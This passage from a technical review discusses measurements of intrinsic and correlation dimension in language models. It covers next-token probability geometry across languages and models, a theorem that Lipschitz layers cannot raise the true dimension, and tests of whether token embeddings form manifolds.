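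The generator's settings can also change the estimate. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Pedashenko and colleagues found that raising it increased the dimension of text from both versions of Qwen3-8B they tried. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that text generated at high temperature has a higher average dimension than human text, so the detector would need recalibrating.

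None of these detection tests includes a generator newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they provide little evidence about whether any threshold would work on text from current models.

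## The dimension of text measured from next-word probabilities

The estimates discussed so far used vectors inside a network, whose coordinates mean something different in every model. A language model's output is easier to compare across models. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form a vector. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, measured the dimension of texts from such vectors and reported a universal value of around 6.5 across several languages and models.

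### Counting pairs of similar predictions

A text of N tokens gives N points, one per position. Each point has one coordinate per vocabulary entry, about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 152,000 for Qwen2.5. Two points are close if the model makes similar predictions at both positions. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) describes such a pair as a possible skip, because deleting the text between the two positions would hardly change what the model predicts next.

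As before, the correlation dimension is the slope of log S(ε) against log ε, where S(ε) is the share of pairs closer than a distance ε. If the dimension is 6.5, about one in 90 of the pairs closer than ε is also closer than ε/2.

The two papers measure distance differently. The 2024 version uses the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions:

distance = 2 arccos [ Σ √(p(w) q(w)) ]

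Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w at the two positions, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and π for predictions with no token in common. The 2025 version uses the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the logarithms of the probabilities:

distance = √[ Σ (log p(w) − log q(w))² ]

These formulas emphasise different tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its square root changes by 0.23. If it rises from one in a million to two in a million, its square root changes by only 0.0004. The logarithm changes by 0.69 in both cases. Likely tokens therefore dominate the 2024 distance, whereas the many thousands of unlikely tokens can dominate the 2025 distance. As Du and Tanaka-Ishii point out, training does little to correct a model's probabilities for rare tokens, but errors in those probabilities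 affect the dimension.

The 2024 version also leaves out every position where one token has a probability of 0.5 or more. If a model is 99% sure of a comma at one position and 99.9% sure at another, the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions is at most about 0.21, on a scale that runs to 3.14. Near-certain positions therefore form a tight cluster for each common word. Du and Tanaka-Ishii show the effect on an English translation of *Don Quixote*, using GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model. Keeping all positions gave a slope below 2 at short distances. With the filter, the slope was 6.42, and the line stayed straight while the share of pairs fell more than a millionfold. This slope is below the Eckmann–Ruelle limit, which is about 9 for that many points and that range of distances.

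They argue that the clusters reflect the behaviour of single words rather than the structure of the text. Independent random draws from a simple distribution reproduce the pattern around the comma, and the clusters look much the same however much context the model receives. This is a reasonable case for leaving the clusters out, but the figure of 6.42 then describes only the positions where the model assigns no next word a high probability, and the line became straight at the cut-off of 0.5.

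The 2025 version has no such filter. It measures the slope of the curve over a range fixed in advance, from the ten closest pairs to the N/2 closest pairs. For a text of 20,000 tokens, the upper limit is 10,000 of about 200 million pairs. Fixing the range prevents researchers from adjusting it until the result looks right. However, the range is again short, because at a dimension of 6.5 its largest distance is only about three times its smallest.

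### Four languages and four models

The 2024 paper bases its universal value partly on 144 books. The standard errors in the table follow from its reported standard deviations.

| Language | Books | Mean dimension | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 32 | 6.81 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Japanese | 16 | 7.30 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| German | 16 | 5.84 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

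The average over all the books is about 6.5, but the mean differs between languages. The Japanese and German means differ by 1.46, or about seven standard errors, and every pair of languages differs by at least three standard errors. The claim of a shared value is more defensible in a looser sense, because the four languages are close together compared with the other systems Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured. A simple model of a growing network had a dimension of 2, and uniform random noise had a dimension above 100.

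The gaps may come from differences between the models rather than between the languages. The paper describes the results as coming from GPT2-xl, but its appendix lists a separate model for each language, and the Chinese one has about twice as many parameters as the others. Each text went through its own model's tokeniser. Language, training data and tokeniser therefore changed together, and any of them could have created or hidden a difference.

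The sample length is also measured in tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii skipped the first 50,000 "words" of each book and used the next 150,000, but these words were the tokeniser's units, so the sample would have covered less of the book if the tokeniser had cut the text into smaller pieces.

The evidence is better for English alone. The average estimate for the English books stayed about the same from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to Yi-34B, a much larger model from a different family. Individual estimates varied more with the Yi models. Du and Tanaka-Ishii thought this might be due to the models' lower numerical precision.

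### One model for eight languages

Using the English GPT-2 for every language would have caused a different problem. Chiu (2026), who built a toolkit for comparing tokenisers, found that GPT-2's tokeniser produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. With Qwen2.5's tokeniser, the ratio is below four.

In 2025, Du and Tanaka-Ishii used a single multilingual model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first 10,000 tokens of ten books in each of eight languages:

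| Language | Mean dimension |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 6.44 |
| German | 6.13 |
| French | 6.10 |
| English | 6.09 |
| Chinese | 5.93 |
| Dutch | 5.77 |
| Italian | 5.63 |
| Spanish | 5.41 |

German had the lowest mean of the four languages in 2024 but the second highest of the eight in 2025. The gap between Japanese and German shrank to 0.31, about 1.3 standard errors. The separate models may well have caused much of the original gap, but the retest can't confirm this because it also changed the distance formula, the length of text and the amount of context.

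Some differences between languages remain. The Japanese mean is 0.51 above the Chinese mean, close to the 0.49 gap in 2024, and both gaps are more than three standard errors. The Japanese mean is also more than three standard errors above the Italian and Spanish means. However, picking out the highest and lowest of eight languages makes such gaps look more significant than they are.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii attribute the variation mainly to genre and style. They note that the German sample includes several philosophical works by Hegel, while the Spanish sample is mostly novels. That is plausible, since the dimensions of the ten English books alone range from 4.70 to 8.41. But because the samples differ in genre, they can't be used to separate the effect of language from that of genre. Translations of the same books could be used for that here too.

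Both studies include the same English translation of *Don Quixote*. Its dimension was 6.42 in the 2024 study and 5.52 in the 2025 study, which used a different model, formula and part of the book. The difference of 0.9 is larger than all but one of the gaps between languages in the table.

### Equal averages with different rankings

The 2025 paper compares models more closely on 60 long articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Each model received the first 20,000 tokens of every article and based each prediction on the previous 512 tokens. The last two columns compare each model with Qwen2.5-32B, article by article.

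| Model | Mean dimension | Correlation | Average difference per article, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.31 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.27 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Falcon3-10B | 6.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The correlations show that Falcon3-10B ranks the articles quite differently from the two Qwen models. The means alone would hide this, because all three are within 0.3 of one another. For example, both Qwen models give the article on Heidegger a higher dimension than the one on Thomas Reid (7.84 against 7.10 with the larger model), but Falcon3-10B gives Heidegger 7.59 and Reid 8.32. Falcon3-10B's estimate differs from Qwen2.5-32B's by more than 1 on seven of the 60 articles.

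One article, on process theism, accounts for part of the low correlation between Falcon3-10B and Qwen2.5-32B. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.63 to about 0.78, which is still below the 0.90 between the two Qwen models.

Models' average estimates can match even when their estimates for single texts don't, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This matters little when estimating the typical dimension of English prose, but which of two articles counts as more complex would sometimes depend on the model. Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe the agreement across models as strong, especially within a family, which is fair for the two Qwen models but overstates the agreement for Falcon3-10B.

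The dimension does at least measure something other than predictability. Across the 60 articles, dimension in Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of −0.01 with perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts the actual next tokens of a text.

### Recall and hallucination on one article

For the process theism article, the estimated dimension was 4.42 with Qwen2.5-32B, 3.56 with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.49 with Falcon3-10B. The article contains a long list of fairly obscure scholars. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a model gets a high dimension if it has memorised the names, and a low one if it has learned only the list's format and so hallucinates plausible names.

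They gave seven models the first 19 names and had each continue the list, which has 26 more. The last column shows the number of correct names in the one continuation the paper prints for each model.

| Model | Average article | Process theism | Label in the paper | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.88 | 3.32 | Hallucinate | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.27 | 3.56 | Hallucinate | None |
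| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.32 | 4.42 | Hallucinate | 2 of 9 |
| Falcon3-1B | 6.03 | 3.28 | Hallucinate | None |
| Falcon3-3B | 6.11 | 3.14 | Hallucinate | None |
| Falcon3-7B | 6.55 | 6.68 | Recall | 3 of 7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 6.56 | 8.49 | Recall | 5 of 9 |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the paper's labels make it look stronger than it is. Falcon3-7B produced three correct names and Qwen2.5-32B two, yet the paper puts them in opposite categories. Du and Tanaka-Ishii discount Qwen2.5-32B's two names, David Ray Griffin and Roland Faber, as relatively well known, but Falcon3-7B's three correct names include the same two. Each continuation involved random sampling, so another run could easily change the count by one. Some of the wrong names also belong to real people. Falcon3-1B's list includes C. S. Lewis, and Qwen2.5-32B's includes Charles Hartshorne, a philosopher whose surname appears in the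 prompt.

If dimension were unrelated to recall, the two models labelled "recall" would have the two highest dimensions by chance one time in 21. That would be modest evidence even if the text had been chosen in advance, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii chose it because the models disagreed about it. They also observe that every model with a dimension below 5 hallucinated. However, the article on the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory, had a dimension between 3.1 and 4.1 with all three models in the main comparison, so a low dimension may well have other causes.

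The fixed fitting range may explain how one list could change the estimate for 20,000 tokens so much. It uses only the closest 10,000 pairs, and 142 positions with nearly identical predictions would supply that many. A list of names could produce such a group if the model made the same vague prediction at the start of each name. A model that could predict which name came next would make a different prediction each time. Measuring the article again without the list would show whether the list is responsible. Testing the wider claim would require many texts of this kind and a threshold fixed beforehand.

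### Changing the script, the vocabulary and the precision

Japanese writers normally mix kanji (Chinese characters) with kana (signs for syllables), but they can also write everything in kana, which changes the tokens of a text without changing its words. Du and Tanaka-Ishii converted ten Japanese books to kana, which made the vocabulary about ten times smaller, and measured both versions with Qwen2.5-7B. The mean dimension was 6.44 for the normal script and 6.57 for kana. A standard measure of repeated word pairs changed much more, from 0.60 to 0.78.

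They conclude that the dimension reflects meaning rather than the surface form of the text. The means support this, but the individual books support it less well. One book rose from 6.77 to 7.68 and another fell from 6.44 to 5.76, which are large changes given that the ten books in normal script span only 0.73. The correlation between the two scripts is about 0.4, and it is close to zero without the book that rose to 7.68. A low correlation isn't surprising with only ten similar books, but the experiment still gives little evidence that the two scripts rank the books in the same order, even though their dimensions are similar on average.

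Of the two papers' experiments, this one comes closest to testing the tokeniser, because it gives the same model the same story split into different tokens. But text written entirely in kana is probably rare in the model's training data, so the experiment also changes how closely the text resembles that data.

Another check reduces the number of coordinates. Du and Tanaka-Ishii assigned each token to a group by the remainder when its ID is divided by the number of groups, then summed the values within each group. The 2024 version sums probabilities, and the 2025 version sums their logarithms. The results below use the 2025 version with Qwen2.5-7B on the encyclopaedia's article on Newton's philosophy.

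| Coordinates | Dimension |
|---|---|
| 151,643 (full vocabulary) | 5.92 |
| 30,000 | 5.79 |
| 10,000 | 5.81 |
| 3,000 | 5.87 |
| 1,000 | 6.38 |
| 300 | 6.77 |

Reducing the number of coordinates to 3,000 hardly changes the estimate. Mathematicians have proved that a random projection of a fractal almost always preserves its dimension if enough coordinates remain, though the theorem assumes infinitely many points. In the 2024 version, the estimate for *Don Quixote* was stable down to 1,000 coordinates, the number that Du and Tanaka-Ishii then used for their large comparison, but in the 2025 version 1,000 would be too few.

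The check shows that the method can run on fewer coordinates, which greatly reduces the computation. The grouping happens after the model has made its predictions, so the text is split into the same tokens throughout. The check therefore doesn't show whether the tokeniser's vocabulary matters, or what would happen if a model had been trained with a smaller one.

Quantisation stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16 bits per parameter with two versions compressed to 4 bits. The mean estimates over the 60 articles were 5.86, 5.90 and 5.93, and either method of compression changed the estimate for each article by 0.14 on average. Changing the model's size within the Qwen family altered the estimates by more than twice as much, and changing the family by nearly four times as much. The small effect of quantisation makes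 low precision a less convincing explanation for the scattered Yi results of 2024, although the two papers used different distances.

### How much context the model receives

Both papers limit how many previous tokens the model can use for a prediction, and the estimate depends heavily on this limit. The 2024 figures are for 80 English books, and the 2025 figures are for the encyclopaedia articles.

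| Tokens of context | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 4 | About 3 |
| 32 | About 6.5 | About 8 |
| 512 | 6.39 | About 6.5 |

Three models from different families (Pythia-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.2-1B) showed the same rise and fall in the estimate in the 2025 version. Du and Tanaka-Ishii think that a model first picks up more variation as its context grows, and later identifies some of it as redundant. The two versions of the method agree only at longer contexts. The 2024 estimate levels off after about 16 tokens, whereas the 2025 estimate overshoots and then falls.

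The measured dimension may keep falling as the context grows beyond 512 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, the article on Newton's philosophy had a dimension of 6.63 with 512 tokens of context and 5.92 with no limit. Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that the choice of context length often makes a negligible difference, but they also use it to explain why the books in eight languages had dimensions below 6.5. A value that depends on context length is hard to treat as a universal constant unless everyone agrees on a standard length.

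The choice of context also affects the comparison with computer code. Programs in C, Java and Python had mean dimensions of 5.07, 5.10 and 5.00, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii contrast with about 6.5 for ordinary text. They measured the programs with unlimited context, so the books are the better comparison. The Spanish books averaged 5.41, which is 0.31 above Java and within sampling error. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also used a different model for the programs, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code.

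### Architectures and controls

The 2025 paper presents its method as working for Mamba as well as for transformers. Mamba processes text by updating a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context. The evidence is a plot for the Newton article, in which all six models (Mamba, GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon3, OpenLLaMA and Yi-1.5) had slopes of around 7. The agreement is encouraging, but one article can't show whether Mamba ranks texts as transformers do, and the results for Falcon3-10B show that models can rank texts differently even when their averages match.

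The dimension measured with two small Pythia models, which have 14 million and 160 million parameters, rose to around 8 near the end of training, above the usual 6.5. Over the same period, the models got worse at repeating a sequence of symbols. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat this as a sign that the models had lost some ability to generalise. They may be right, but the claim that well-trained models converge on 6.5 becomes hard to test if a different value counts as evidence of poor training. A test would need to identify well-trained models without using their dimension.

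The controls are stronger. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii shuffled the words of English books, the average dimension rose from about 6.4 to 13.0. Shuffling also raises the estimate for hidden layers when the cloud contains all the tokens of one prompt. When they replaced GPT2-xl's weights with random ones, the average rose to 80. So a value near 6.5 depends on both a trained model and text in its normal order, and neither the estimator nor the transformer's design is enough to produce it.

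A further test used artificial text of zeros and ones, generated by a grammar with a setting that controls how predictable the sequence is. This let the researchers compare the estimates with a complexity they controlled. OpenLLaMA-13B's estimates rose from near zero for highly predictable sequences to above ten for highly unpredictable ones. The rise was not linear, so the order of the estimates is more informative than their values.

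Making a text less coherent can either raise or lower its dimension. Shuffling the words raises it, but jumping between subjects can lower it. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write deliberately disjointed passages, which had an average dimension of 3.96 when measured with Falcon3-10B, compared with 5.04 for GPT-4o's normal prose. The normal passages were also well below the 6.56 measured for the encyclopaedia articles with the same model, possibly because they were much shorter or because they were machine-written.

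Next-token probabilities might miss what a model expects further ahead, since two positions could have the same likely next word but different continuations. Du and Tanaka-Ishii therefore describe their 2024 estimates as lower bounds. In 2025 they joined the vectors from three or five consecutive positions into one longer vector and measured the dimension again. The slope at short distances stayed about the same, so single-position vectors seem to be enough, at least for the next few tokens.

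### Why a new model family doesn't isolate the tokeniser

Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 differ in tokeniser, training data and design, so their disagreement about the 60 articles can't be traced to any one of these. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists different tokenisers, model sizes and training histories as limits on its comparison of intrinsic dimension in the hidden layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. It also warns that typing errors change how a tokeniser splits the text, so comparing clean and damaged text can mix this effect with a real change in the model's processing.

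The tokeniser is likely to affect next-token probabilities. If one tokeniser keeps "Whitehead" whole and another splits it into "White" and "head", the second adds a position after "White", where a model given text about process theism will assign "head" a probability close to 1. The 2024 version would probably filter out that position, while the 2025 version would keep it. Splitting words into more tokens also means that 512 tokens of context and the first 20,000 tokens of an article cover less text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that the difference in article length had little effect for most of their models.

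Models from different families sometimes share a tokeniser. *TokSuite* notes that Meta reused GPT-2's for its OPT models, so comparing GPT-2 with OPT would hold the tokeniser fixed while the training data changed. The 14 TokSuite models use different tokenisers but share an architecture, a training collection and the starting values for any tokens they have in common. Their vocabularies range from 259 entries, for a tokeniser that works on single bytes, to more than 256,000. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* adds models that differ in vocabulary size, including ones with 8,192 and 98,304 entries.

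Nobody appears to have published correlation dimensions for either set of models. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) trains small models on simulated physical systems and isolates the effect of turning continuous data into tokens. However, it measures how smoothly the models' representations respond to small changes in the input, rather than the dimension of those representations. One of the systems, the Lorenz attractor, has a known dimension, so the same models could also be used to test whether next-token probabilities recover it.

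The closest controlled result is for word vectors. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) used two older methods, Word2Vec and FastText, to train vectors on the same news articles with three tokenisers. Both methods give each token one fixed vector regardless of context. The table gives maximum-likelihood estimates of intrinsic dimension from 10,000 vectors of 300 coordinates each.

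| Tokeniser | Word2Vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (pieces of words) | 24.8 | 11.4 |
| Byte-pair encoding (pieces of words) | 24.7 | 12.0 |
| Splitting at spaces (whole words) | 27.0 | 10.7 |

The training method affected the estimates much more than the tokeniser did. Whole words gave the highest estimate with Word2Vec and the lowest with FastText, so the tokeniser had no consistent effect. Kataiwa and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report only one value for each combination, so some of the smaller differences might disappear if they repeated the training. We also can't infer much from this result about next-token probabilities, which depend on the whole preceding text.

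A direct test would run Du and Tanaka-Ishii's method on all 14 TokSuite models with the same 60 articles. It would need to cut each article at the same character rather than the same token, and give every model the same preceding text. If the means stayed near 6.5 but the articles' ranking differed between models, the tokeniser could explain at least some of the disagreement between Qwen2.5 and Falcon3.

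## A 2026 argument that consistent layer profiles do not track the true dimension

In both image classifiers and language models, estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to rise in the early layers and fall later, and this pattern recurs across many networks and data sets. Schulte and Rügamer don't dispute these measurements, but they argue that the pattern must reflect something other than the true dimension, because the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next.

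### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A map is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed, finite factor L, however large. Multiplication by a weight matrix, convolution, pooling, the usual normalisation steps and activation functions such as ReLU all meet this condition. So does any sequence of them, because their factors multiply.

Schulte and Rügamer use two standard definitions of dimension. The pointwise dimension at a point x is

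d(x) = the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to 0

where P(r) is the probability that a data point falls within distance r of x. If P(r) is proportional to r^d at small distances, the limit is d. The Hausdorff dimension describes a whole set of points. Cover the set with small pieces as economically as possible, raise the diameter of each piece to the power s, and add up the results. As the pieces shrink, the total grows without limit if s is below the Hausdorff dimension and goes to zero if s is above it.

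The proof for the pointwise dimension is short. Take all the data within a small distance ρ of x, and suppose its share of the total is ρ^d. After the layer, this data lies within Lρ of x's new position. A ball of radius r = Lρ around that position therefore contains a share of at least (r/L)^d. Taking logarithms and dividing by log r, which is negative for small r, gives

log P(r) / log r ≤ d − d log L / log r

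As r shrinks, the last term goes to zero, so the new dimension is at most d. A layer can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a sheet onto a line, but can't raise it. If another Lipschitz map can undo the layer, the dimension stays the same.

TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both converge to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows and the neighbours get closer, and GRIDE estimates the same quantity. Yet their estimates rise in the early layers of many networks.

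Underestimation can explain the contradiction only if the estimator misses a larger share of the true dimension at some layers than at others. If it always returned half the true dimension, a rise in its estimates from 30 to 100 would mean the true dimension had risen from 60 to 200, which is impossible. But the true dimension could be 200 at both layers if the estimator missed 85% of it at the first and half of it at the second.

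If the estimates are lower bounds, as papers usually say, the theorem implies that the photographs have at least as many dimensions as the highest estimate at any layer. The peak of 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found would then be a better guide to the dimension of their photographs than a low estimate made from the pixels. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the estimates are never too high.

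Mixing image classes doesn't explain the rise either. The pointwise dimension is local, so the theorem applies to each class separately even if every class lies on its own surface. Schulte and Rügamer found the early rise within single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34 and in the other convolutional networks they tested.

### Why text representations have dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer also show more simply that the vectors at each layer have a Hausdorff dimension and a pointwise dimension of zero. A tokeniser's vocabulary is finite, so one could put all possible prompts of finite length in a numbered list. Each prompt gives one vector per position at each layer, so the vectors a model can produce would also fit in a numbered list, and any such set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. The pointwise dimension is zero because, if a vector occurs with positive probability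 c, the probability P(r) of a ball of radius r around it is at least c, however small r is. As r goes to zero, log P(r) therefore stays finite while log r goes to minus infinity.

This holds for any deterministic model, Lipschitz or not, and the mathematics appears sound. But it makes the true dimension useless as a standard for language models, because the dimension is zero for every model, layer and corpus. Any estimate above zero would be wrong, and the theorem about layers would rule nothing out.

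Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the result to images. They argue that light varies continuously and pixels are only a finite record of it, whereas there is no smooth path from one word to another. But stored photographs also form a finite set, so the distinction depends on what researchers take the data to represent. Someone who regards sentences as samples from a continuous range of meanings could argue that the result doesn't apply to text either.

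### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer measured last-token vectors for 10,000 WikiText prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B. They ran GRIDE at six scales. The smallest scale used the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours, and the largest used the ratio of the distances to the 64th and 32nd. The three models had fairly similar profiles, and the estimates rose mainly in the early layers.

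They then looked at the distances themselves, which grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by about the same amount. Adding a similar amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The table shows what TwoNN would return if every point had the same two distances.

| Distances to the two nearest neighbours | Ratio | Estimate |
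|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 1.10 | 10.5 |
| 2 and 2.1 (adding 1 to each) | 1.05 | 20.5 |
| 2 and 2.2 (doubling each) | 1.10 | 10.5 |

In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates came down a little.

Schulte and Rügamer attribute the growing distances to growing vectors. In the language models, the average vector length increased through the layers much as the distances did. They suggest that a model adds each prompt's context to the prompt's last token, which moves the prompts apart. But doubling the length of every vector would leave the estimates unchanged, as the last row shows. Longer vectors can affect the estimates only if the arrangement of the points also changes. In the convolutional networks, the vectors generally got shorter with depth, but the estimates still rose in the early layers.

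*IdEst* (2026) shows how much the arrangement of points can affect an estimate, using points spaced evenly along a helix, which is one-dimensional. Almost every point has one nearest neighbour on each side, both at the same distance, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances is zero. With 200 points, only the two end points contribute to the sum in TwoNN's maximum-likelihood formula, which gives about 200 / (2 × 0.69), or 144. Adding more points increases this estimate, while an estimate based on the minimum spanning tree approaches the correct value of 1. An estimate based on distance ratios could therefore be higher at one layer than another only because the points there are more evenly spaced.

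Schulte and Rügamer reject two other explanations. One is that wider layers raise the estimates because points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be about equally far apart. But every layer of the three language models has the same width, 4,096 coordinates, and in the convolutional networks the estimates did not rise and fall with the width. In a controlled test, the estimates for a 50-dimensional ball hardly changed when the researchers placed it in spaces with more coordinates.

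The other is that vectors from different prompts become closer to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, and didn't follow the rise and fall of the estimates.

The quantity that did follow the estimates was von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly a cloud's variance is spread over perpendicular directions. If p₁, p₂, and so on are the directions' shares of the total variance, then

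S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Ten equal shares give an entropy of log 10. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64, the logarithm of about 1.9. Like the participation ratio, the entropy describes the whole cloud rather than small neighbourhoods. Schulte and Rügamer found that it rose and fell with the estimates in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suggest that the profile reflects variance spreading across more linear directions in the early layers and concentrating again in later ones.

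Ansuini and colleagues' controls suggest that the spread of variance can't be the whole explanation. Their linear measure rose and fell even in the untrained VGG-16, where the TwoNN profile was nearly flat. Matching the variances of the trained network's cloud also didn't reproduce its TwoNN estimate. Schulte and Rügamer compared entropy with dimension only in trained networks, so repeating the comparison with random weights would be a good test.

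### How far the theorem applies

Self-attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens, isn't Lipschitz for inputs of unlimited size. Its weights depend on products of the vectors, so the possible stretching grows as the vectors get longer. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this and point out that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. That is probably enough, because transformers usually normalise the vectors before self-attention, which keeps them bounded. Without normalisation, one could still divide the space into bounded regions and apply the theorem to each.

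The use of last-token vectors creates a bigger problem. The theorem compares everything that enters a layer with everything that leaves it, but self-attention computes the last token's new vector from the earlier tokens' vectors as well as its own. If prompts of equal length all end in "the", their last-token vectors are identical before the first layer, so the cloud is a single point. After that layer, each vector depends on the rest of its prompt, and the cloud spreads out. If we treat the earlier words as varying continuously, the true dimension of the last-token cloud has increased. It can't exceed the dimension of all the prompt's vectors taken together, but that is a much weaker limit.

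Vision transformers provide an example that doesn't rely on treating words as continuous. Schulte and Rügamer measured the CLS token, an extra vector that the network attaches to every image and uses to collect information from the image's patches. This vector is the same for every image at the input, so its cloud has dimension zero there. The dimension has to rise for the vector to carry any information about the image.

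The theorem therefore counts most against the profiles of convolutional networks, where researchers record a layer's whole output. But the theorem describes what happens as distances shrink to zero, whereas estimators use the distances between neighbours in a finite sample.

Suppose 1,000 points are scattered at random over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide. A point's nearest neighbour is about 0.0005 away on average, which is five times the width of the strip, so an estimator will return about 1. Then let a layer multiply the width by 10,000, turning the strip into a square. The average distance to the nearest neighbour becomes about 0.016, which is small compared with either side, and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with a factor of 10,000, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after it. We would need about 250,000 points to reduce the average neighbour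 distance in the original strip to a tenth of the strip's width.

The estimate rose because the layer magnified a direction in which the points had barely varied. The true dimension stayed the same, but the representation did change, and that change may well matter to later layers, which could otherwise lose such a small variation in noise.

### Interpretations that are still possible

The early rise in a convolutional network can't be an increase in the true dimension. The theorem doesn't rule out claims about how many directions the points vary in at a particular distance. It also doesn't rule out Cheng and colleagues' claim that the peak in language models marks a stage of processing, since that claim also rests on probes and on which texts are neighbours. The fall towards the output could come from a fall in the true dimension or from a change in the spacing of the points.

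Schulte and Rügamer go further, concluding that the estimates are not at all indicative of the true dimension. This seems too strong. The contradiction shows that other influences can outweigh the true dimension, but the true dimension may still have some influence. In their test on balls, the estimates were too low but still rose as the true dimension increased.

Later papers still use the profiles but interpret them more carefully. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason to use the profiles for studying the geometry of representations. It adapts DANCo, the estimator that was nearly right on the 70-dimensional cube. In four pretrained convolutional networks, the adapted estimator's values rose and fell across layers much as those from TwoNN and maximum likelihood did.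 This agreement makes it less likely that the profile comes only from underestimation that varies between layers.

The height of the peak is much less certain. DANCo normally uses the average angle between the directions to a point's neighbours. Huang and colleagues tried a version that ignores this average, and near the peak the usual version gave estimates 100 to 214 lower. They link such gaps to differences in the lengths of the vectors. In a simulation with 70 true dimensions, these differences reduced DANCo's estimate to 22.8, and removing them raised it to 71.9. A layer that evened out the lengths of its vectors might therefore appear to triple its dimension.

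Osman and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Cheng on the original study of the peak, describe Schulte and Rügamer's result as a challenge to dimension estimates in general. They still consider the middle-layer peak a genuine property of how models organise their representations. The peak was fairly stable at neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512, and it appeared whether a point's neighbours ended in the same word or in different words. This is good evidence that the peak isn't an artefact of the chosen neighbourhood size, but it doesn't show that the true dimension peaks in the middle layers.

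Osman and colleagues were more sceptical of a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which appeared in samples close to their threshold between measuring single words and measuring the vocabulary. Vectors for the same word cluster less tightly in those layers, which makes the estimate switch between the two. They call the peak an artefact of this switch. The second rise that Cheng and colleagues found near the output may have a similar cause, since ordinary text contains words of every frequency.

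### A proposed test for estimators

Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimal requirement for future estimators, that estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They accept that an estimator could meet this requirement and still be wrong.

A reasonable estimator can also fail the requirement. With 1,000 points, the narrow strip is practically indistinguishable from a slightly noisy line, so an estimator that correctly returns 1 for noisy lines and 2 for squares will return a higher value once a layer stretches the strip into a square. It could meet the requirement only by getting noisy lines or squares wrong.

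The test would be fairer with samples large enough to reveal variation in the narrowest direction, though nobody knows how large that is for a trained network. It also needs to use a layer's whole output, because the true dimension of last-token or CLS vectors can rise from one layer to the next.

### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface at all

A single estimate for a whole cloud makes most sense if the dimension is the same everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether this condition holds for the embedding tables of four language models. A manifold, such as the surface of a sphere, is a space in which a small enough patch around any point resembles flat space of a fixed dimension.

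For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted the tokens within various distances and plotted the count against distance on logarithmic axes. The slope estimates the dimension near that token. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant over distances that are short compared with the manifold's bends. They also tested a looser model called a fibre bundle, in which every point of a large-scale shape has the same kind of small-scale spread. The narrow strip is an example of a fibre bundle. Its slope is 2 at distances below its width and approaches 1 at larger distances.

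A significant change in slope counts against a manifold. In a fibre bundle, the slope can only fall as the distance grows, so a significant increase counts against a fibre bundle as well. The threshold for significance was a p-value of 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Rejections of a fibre bundle | Median dimension at short distances | Median dimension at longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
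| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
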